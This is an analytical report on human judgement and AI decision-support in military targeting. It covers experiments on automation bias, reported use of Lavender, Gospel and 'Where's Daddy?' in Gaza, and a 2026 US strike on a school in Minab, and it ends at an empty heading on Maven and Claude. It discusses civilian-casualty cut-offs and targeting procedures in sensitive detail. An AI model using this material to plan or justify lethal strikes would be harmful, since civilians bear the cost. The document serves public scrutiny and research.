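A quarter of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters would accept no more than 30 deaths, and another quarter would accept 200 or more. Approval of a strike expected to kill 100 people could therefore depend on which officer was on duty. Combat experience made no significant difference to the answers. The averages are useless because a single answer of one million would be enough to produce a mean of about 11,448 deaths, which was the officers' mean limit.

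Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. The table also leaves out everyone who chose "none" or "almost any number", so it understates the range of opinion.

Americans set higher limits on acceptable civilian deaths than other participants and disagreed more among themselves. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. This difference is weak evidence of what either army permits in war, where commanders follow cut-off values and rules of engagement set by others. The survey also predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023.

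Statman and colleagues also tested whether people took the target's value into account, as they should. They divided each person's limit for the headquarters by their limit for the air base. On average, the ratio was clearly above one for academics and officers, but not for the public. The officers' response was uneven. Their median limit was 50 for both targets, but the top quarter of their answers started at 200 for the headquarters and 100 for the air base.

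Some participants also read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths. This estimate matters when deciding whether to attack, but it should not change the maximum number of deaths that the target could justify. It might still do so through anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just considered. In a classic demonstration described in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025), a wheel of fortune was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and people who saw the higher number gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African.

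The Hebrew report concludes that the number 30 influenced academics and the public but not officers. The evidence for this is weak. Academics and the public gave lower limits after seeing the number, but differences of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Officers' limits showed almost no difference. If anchoring does affect commanders, it could matter in practice, because they usually see a collateral damage estimate before deciding.

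### Whether the experts really disagree

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study, points out that participants may have differed about the military advantage as well as the value of civilian lives. They were told only that bombing the headquarters would have considerable strategic value. If one officer imagined that it would shorten the war by a month, and another that it would delay the next attack by a day, they could apply the same moral standard and still give very different limits. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though real commanders also have to guess what a strike will achieve.

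Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number at all. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says international courts have convicted people for failing to take precautions, but never for excessive harm alone. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical article about the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

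Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman argue that experts can still agree when the expected harm is very small or very large relative to the target's value. Most contested strikes fall between those extremes, where the experiment found no consensus that could serve as a standard for assessing a commander's or a machine's judgement.

People also seem to give less weight to a possible victim whose identity they do not know. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

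### A robot that gave random advice

Whether a target is military is a question of fact, so researchers can mark people's answers right or wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used such questions to test how people respond when a machine contradicts them. They ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online.

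In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

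The robot could not interpret the pictures, and it disagreed in half the rounds whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants at the introduction that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, but nobody told them its advice was random. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

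| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024), describes this as a fall in accuracy from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The lower figures cover only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed with participants. In the other half, participants nearly always kept their answers, so accuracy over the whole mission probably fell about half as far, to roughly 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online.

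The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Participants' uncertainty mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed, compared with 66 for those who did not. When the robot happened to agree, confidence rose by about 16 points, although the agreement contained no information.

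Participants were less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be harder to persuade people to attack than to persuade them not to. If real operators behave the same way, the overall reversal rate overstates how easily a faulty machine's advice could lead them to kill civilians.

### Why random advice lowers accuracy

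Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees at random. In every 100 disagreements, the participant's first answer will be right about 72 times. A participant who always gives in will turn those answers into mistakes and correct the other 28, ending up with about 28 correct answers instead of the 72 they would have kept by ignoring the robot.

Let *p* be the participant's initial accuracy and *r* the chance of giving in, and assume that people give in equally often whether they were right or wrong. Then:

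accuracy after a disagreement = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1)

Whenever *p* is above one half, accuracy falls as *r* rises. The formula predicts about 46 per cent for the laboratory experiment, but participants scored 54 per cent because they gave in more often when their first answer was wrong. The online result of 41 per cent is below the predicted 45 per cent, and the reason is not clear from the published averages.

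A reliable adviser would reverse the effect. Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. In 100 rounds, both would be right in about 65 and both wrong in about 3. They would disagree in the other 32, and the adviser would be right in about 25 of those, or nearly four out of five. A participant who never gave in would score 72 per cent, and one who always gave in would score 90. One who gave in to 58 per cent of disagreements, as the laboratory participants did, would score about 82.

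The same willingness to defer would therefore have made participants about ten points more accurate with a good adviser. Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. But participants never learned which answers were right, and six disagreements in 12 rounds are not especially suspicious. Two people who are each right 72 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would disagree in about 40 per cent of rounds, and in six or more rounds out of 12 in about one mission in three.

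The experiments show that people rely heavily on a machine of unknown quality when they are unsure of themselves, and that admitting the machine is fallible does not stop them. The experiments do not establish an error rate for drone crews, because the participants were untrained, the task tested memory for symbols, and the researchers set the robot's accuracy at chance. To know when to defer, operators would need to know the machine's error rate under mission conditions and have a realistic idea of their own.

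### Friend or foe in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to a military one. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

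People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after the AI advised them. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

These rates measure reliance rather than automation bias, because they also include people who accepted correct advice. Many participants were also close to guessing. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 for someone tossing a coin. When *p* is one half in the formula above, following random advice does not lower accuracy. An experienced aircraft spotter would lose much more accuracy by following it.

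People changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and completely hid one feature of the aircraft. This fits the idea that pressure increases reliance, but the effect of time alone is unclear because both conditions changed together. The result can't safely be extended to approvals of air strikes within seconds, which some reports describe in Gaza and others dispute.

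### Cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

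In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures are shares of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

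The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The young members of the public barely reacted to either description. Operators should pay attention to evidence of reliability, but Holbrook's participants had none.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused the difference. Cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill to adjust for. The public had taken the test in 2022, before the spread of AI chatbots. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

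They also report that both groups often showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. The crew of the Vincennes did something similar when it discounted the ship's correct data about the Iranian airliner. But the reported rate of about 45 per cent (229 of 516 rounds with AI advice) is probably much too high. If the AI was right in about half of those rounds, cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Since most cadets could identify the aircraft unaided, many probably had nothing to change because they had already given the right answer.

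The test also left out mistakes of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These may be the more dangerous kind for civilians near a target. An operator who expects software to flag every child might stop looking for children, and so fail to notice one the software missed.

Of these results, the cadets' are the most relevant to operators who check a machine's identification, and the officers' to commanders who weigh civilian deaths. But the cadets spent about 12 minutes on an online survey, for a small amount of course credit, with an AI that was wrong about half the time, whereas a crew in the field may supervise a system for months without seeing it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

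A more accurate machine can weaken the human check while still reducing the number of mistakes that remain. Suppose a system misidentifies 100 of 1,000 targets and its operator catches half of the errors, leaving 50. A better system misidentifies only 10 of 1,000, but the operator has come to trust it and catches just one, leaving nine.

### Ways to make people check

Some remedies try to make people think before they accept a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI. They suggest requiring operators to deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or having the machine give advice only on request. Requiring a written reason for each approval would follow the same logic.

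The experiments give reason for caution, because participants had to commit to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still gave in when it disagreed. They could no longer see the symbol in the picture and could check their answer only against memory, so more reflection could not have helped them much.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations from the machine can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. For a strike, independent verification might mean looking at the original video before seeing the software's label, or asking a second analyst who has not seen the label. Both take time, and armed forces are adopting this software largely to make decisions faster.

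## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after October 2023 is the most closely reported case of a military using AI software to find targets among civilians. The programs were decision-support systems, and accounts differ sharply over how much checking people did before approving strikes. Most accounts come from Israeli officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

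Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that Gospel combines information such as phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports that the recommendations included the homes of suspected low-ranking militants.

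Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said the system produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war, whereas officers had previously produced about 50 a year for Gaza. In 2014 and 2021 the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of useful ones within weeks, but it did not run out in 2023. Israel says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of that war, about 430 a day, roughly three times the rate of May 2021.

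Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, according to six intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Its developers trained it on data about known militants, and it then searched for similar characteristics among other residents. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a system could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many people in a war change phones and move for ordinary reasons.

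One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data also included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A system trained on their data will tend to give high scores to others who live and communicate as they do.

The third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people already on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home.

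### From a score to a strike

The man in this example is invented, but each step follows the officers' accounts. He is a teacher whose cousin fights for Hamas. They are in the same WhatsApp group, the teacher has changed phones twice in a year, and Lavender gives him a score of 82.

Someone has to decide which scores make a person a target. If a unit lowers the threshold from 85 to 80 because it has run out of names, a teacher whose score falls between the two becomes a target, though he has done nothing new. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described lowering the threshold in this way, and said that superiors had shouted at his unit to bring them more targets.

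An officer then listens to a voice on the teacher's phone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women and a female voice probably meant a mistake. The teacher's voice is male, so the officer approves him. The check cannot distinguish one man from another, so the officer would also have approved the teacher's brother if he had borrowed the phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose in this way, when a militant had passed a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

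Next, an officer enters the teacher's name in the tracking program. Relatively junior officers could do this. One said he had added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

That evening the teacher's phone appears to be at his home address. Before anyone bombs the building, an officer estimates how many civilians are inside. The most careful method is to hack the teacher's phone and listen to the people around him, or to trace the phones of the building's other residents, but this could take more than an hour. Kingsley reports that officers routinely used a cruder model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with the level before the war, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 24 people used to live in the teacher's building and phone use in the sector has fallen by three quarters,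 the estimate is six.

The model's estimates could be badly wrong because displaced families crowded into the houses that were still occupied. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that people also had no electricity to charge their phones after Israel cut the power lines, so a phone could be off while its owner was still there. On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City while attacking a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, and the neighbourhood had largely emptied, so the model's estimate would have been a handful of people. Two survivors listed 52 people who had been inside, of whom at least 42 died. American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model that month.

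The planners also choose the bomb. Three of the officers in the Lavender report said they used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive ones, and that such a bomb usually brought down the whole house. The aircraft might not arrive for hours. In one strike that November, no one had checked the target's location for seven hours. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

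Eleven officers who helped select targets said that after a strike, the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The officers using the model therefore had almost no way to learn how often it was wrong.

### What the 10 per cent error rate measures

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until then, but after the check the army allowed officers to adopt its lists without reviewing the evidence behind each name, according to +972 Magazine.

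The 10 per cent error rate applies to the people Lavender marked, not to Gaza's whole population. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. If 10 per cent of them were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people, or about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender could therefore classify nearly every civilian correctly and still be wrong about one in ten of the people it marked.

A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about 3.4 percentage points, so sampling error matters less than the choice of threshold. If 1,000 people score above 85 and 100 of them are civilians, the error rate is 10 per cent. If lowering the threshold to 80 adds 500 people who resemble militants less closely, 150 of them civilians, the error rate rises to 17 per cent (250 out of 1,500) with the same software. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to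 flag police officers and civil defence workers.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct, and the military has not published the sample. A person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter, and someone else may be carrying a correctly identified fighter's phone. The share of strikes aimed at the wrong person could therefore have been well above 10 per cent.

B. still defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument has some support, since fear and expectation misled the crews in Uruzgan and on the Vincennes. Nobody has published an error rate for analysts who identified militants by hand in the same weeks, so the 10 per cent figure is not enough to tell whether Lavender was more or less accurate than they were.

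### How many civilian deaths commanders allowed

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, Israeli military leaders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. The order applied to strikes on the lowest-ranking militants as well as commanders. In earlier Gaza wars, according to Kingsley, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more.

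The next day, a second order limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day. The leadership removed this limit two days later.

The officers in the Lavender report gave similar limits for junior militants, 15 civilian deaths according to one and 20 according to another. B. said that his unit hardly considered civilian casualties in the first week. He said the limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and later rose again. The military accepted far more civilian deaths when it targeted a few senior commanders. One source said that it authorised about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

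The American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off value for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

Israel later tightened its limits on endangering civilians. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes endangering more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer.

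### A thousand recommendations

If Lavender recommends 1,000 men and 100 of them are civilians, the voice check removes none of the civilians, because they are all men. At 20 seconds each, checking all 1,000 recommendations takes about five and a half hours. Researching each man for an hour would take one analyst 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work.

Suppose that 200 of the men live alone, 300 live with three other people, 300 with eight and 200 with fifteen. The other residents are all civilians, the estimates of who is at home are correct, and each bomb kills everyone in the house. The 100 wrongly marked men are spread evenly across the four kinds of household.

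| Rule | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, cut-off value of 20 | 1,000 | 900 | 6,400 |
| The same, but with no wrong targets | 900 | 900 | 5,670 |
| At home, cut-off value of 5 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| At home, cut-off value of 0 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Away from home, with nobody nearby | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

With a cut-off value of 20, a perfect machine would prevent 730 civilian deaths, or 11 per cent. Lowering the value to five would prevent 85 per cent of civilian deaths without any improvement to the machine, but half of the militants would survive. Attacking the militants away from their homes would prevent even more deaths. The officers said the army chose homes because people were easiest to find there, so it would probably have reached fewer than 900 militants in the open.

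Misidentification caused 730 of the deaths, and the other 5,670 were collateral damage. Whether the collateral deaths were excessive depends on the military value of killing each militant, and one officer called the junior militants "garbage targets".

If officers detected only half of the other residents, they would count four in a house with eight, and the house would pass a cut-off of five. Civilian deaths under that cut-off would rise from 950 to 3,380.

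### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and does not contain a list of confirmed militants whom officers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and require commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. The IDF also rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also publicly defended the use of Lavender.

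The IDF blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. The six officers partly agreed, and described tunnels under hospitals and schools. But they said the strikes on junior militants typically hit homes where no military activity was taking place.

Much of the statement is compatible with the officers' accounts, because it describes what the directives required, while the officers described what their units did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that Israeli targeting procedures are thought to differ between sectors and commanders. Some of the officers who spoke to Kingsley said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three others said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this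 was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The IDF's statement also says that it uses no artificial intelligence that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, which is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In 2023, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results, chose a threshold and had used the system in May 2021, and that people make the final decisions. He was plainly describing a system that tries to predict who is a militant, though it may not have been Lavender, or the military may no longer have been using it.

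### What other evidence supports the officers

Israel has confirmed that it uses Gospel to produce targets quickly and that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October. It has also confirmed that Lavender exists, but describes it as only a database. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law website Opinio Juris that compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

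The order allowing 20 deaths is the best supported of the disputed details. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents. Seventeen people described the phone model. Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be operational data from Israel's system for monitoring evacuations, which the military had apparently put online by mistake.

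The best-known numbers about Lavender are less secure. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, and the 20 seconds is B.'s account of his own work. Officers with first-hand knowledge reported the 10 per cent error rate, but no outsider has seen the check behind it. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's story relied on the same six people, so it is not independent confirmation. Two years later, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) still describes journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts as the main source of information about Lavender.

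The two investigations also describe the program differently. The officers in the first describe software that scores people. In the second, 16 soldiers and officials describe long-standing databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Both accounts could be accurate if a scoring program fed its results into the Lavender database.

The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The army reportedly did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, so if both dates are right, few strikes can have followed the procedure Lavender is notorious for. But another officer remembered tens of thousands of names going into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. This disagreement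 makes any estimate of how many people died because of Lavender very uncertain.

### Machine error, thin review and permissive rules

Some strikes show the effect of the military's rules almost in isolation. Israel twice bombed the home or family home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 it first telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, after the military had made roof warnings optional, it gave no warning and used a guided one-ton bomb, killing al-Najjar and 20 members of his family. The military knew who he was and hit the right building, so a better algorithm would not have prevented his relatives' deaths.

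The army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. By the fourteenth day, according to +972 Magazine, people in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. The approval therefore cannot explain most of these roughly 3,000 deaths. Software may still have contributed to them, because officers were already using Gospel, and Lavender as an auxiliary tool.

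Commanders decided how much officers had to check, so the officers' cursory review is hard to separate from the rules they were given. The officers said they did not have to examine the evidence behind a name and had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. In experiments that measure deference to machines, by contrast, people are free to disagree and choose not to. Training against automation bias would have done little for an officer who was instructed to check only that the voice was male.

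Commanders also influenced Lavender's errors. They accepted a known error rate, and officers changed the score threshold when targets ran short. The army first decided to attack every Hamas fighter regardless of rank, then turned to automation because its staff could not research tens of thousands of people by hand. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with a German news site, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis, which finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. How far that finding applies to a particular strike depends on how the unit used the score.

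Even perfect records would not let investigators divide the deaths among three causes in shares that add up to 100 per cent. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, removing the wrong targets prevents 730 deaths and lowering the cut-off value to five prevents 5,450, for a total of 6,180. Doing both prevents only 5,590, because some of the wrongly marked men live in houses that would already be spared under the lower value. Either change alone would prevent the 590 deaths that make up the difference, so whoever assigns blame has to decide which cause to attribute them to.

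Software can also increase civilian harm when it works correctly. If each strike on a house kills several civilians and the rules allow it, a system that finds ten times as many houses leads to roughly ten times as many deaths, even if a militant lives in every one. Speed is central to Ben Daniel's argument in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). He adds that the systems made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible.

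It is hard to say how much less Israel would have bombed without the software. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), Anadolu Agency's Turkish summary of the same investigation, recounts an exchange two days into the campaign. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. If the account is accurate, the pressure to bomb came before the large target lists, and without the software the air force might have carried out as many strikes after researching the targets less.

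The rules probably account for more of the civilian deaths than Lavender's mistakes do, since a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths applied to strikes on correctly identified militants as well as on the wrong people. To measure the share due to each, investigators would need the file for each strike, showing which system proposed the target, what the officer checked, how many civilians the officer expected to kill and who was in the building. In December 2024 the military said that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes.

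## The school strike in Minab

The target files behind the strikes in Gaza are still secret, but leaks from an American inquiry have revealed much of what was wrong with one file from the American and Israeli war on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years.

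The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what is known about the cause comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### From naval base to school

In 2013 the building stood inside a base of the naval branch of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that by 2016 a fence separated it from the rest of the base. Workers also removed nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports that Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike dated the last of the new walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch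 and playground markings.

The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Guards or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the town. All the pupils were civilians, but the base next door was a lawful target.

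### The morning of the strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran. When news came that bombs had started falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

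The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships fire at coordinates set in advance. There was no pilot overhead who might have noticed children in the yard. Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three in quick succession, the second of which hit a prayer room where the head teacher had moved pupils after the first. Bloomberg counts two on the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish the number but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. If enough time passed between the missiles, someone might have been able to stop the later ones.

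The Americans probably aimed at the school building itself. Their data marked it as a military target, and a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the missile had not gone astray, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The Americans had therefore misidentified the school, and a more accurate missile or a lower casualty cut-off value would probably not have prevented the strike.

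### How many people died

By evening, doctors at the local hospital had counted at least 108 bodies and thought there were more. State media reported about 150 deaths the next day and later 168. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Other counts range more widely:

| Source | Deaths | Children among the dead |
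|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157–168, of whom it named 157 | 123 named |
| Iranian officials, quoted in March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, quoted in July | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars figure is the best supported, because Airwars researchers spent months confirming the identities of the dead. The 123 children were all 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school. The prosecutor also lists 26 teachers, as well as seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although the prosecutor's categories add up to 155 instead of 156.

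The highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, is doubtful because Airwars has named more than twice that many adults. State media had earlier given 168 as the total number of dead, so someone may have mistaken it for the number of children. 168 has also become a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

### What American investigators reportedly found

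In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop military targets. Investigators had considered whether AI or other software was to blame. Officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common kind of human error in war.

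In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators cite reports that an analyst recognised the school in 2019 but recorded the change in a digital tool with no connection to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The rush at the start of the war cannot explain those failures.

CNN reported in July on the period just before the attack, when senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development software (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Two sources told Cohen that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in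 a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the warnings mentioned a school.

In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. To keep up, staff used an AI-assisted program called Maven, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission that the West Point experiment did not cover.

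Erfan's headline overstates the findings by presenting them as the Pentagon blaming AI. The March and September accounts are compatible, since software can fail to catch a mistake that people made years earlier. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame to another agency or a contractor.

The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. But he said the lists were well known to be out of date when he worked there. More staff would have improved the chances of finding the school, but the centre had not corrected the record before the cuts.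 Its remaining employees cannot investigate the attack, officials told The Intercept (2026).

The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

### What Maven and Claude did

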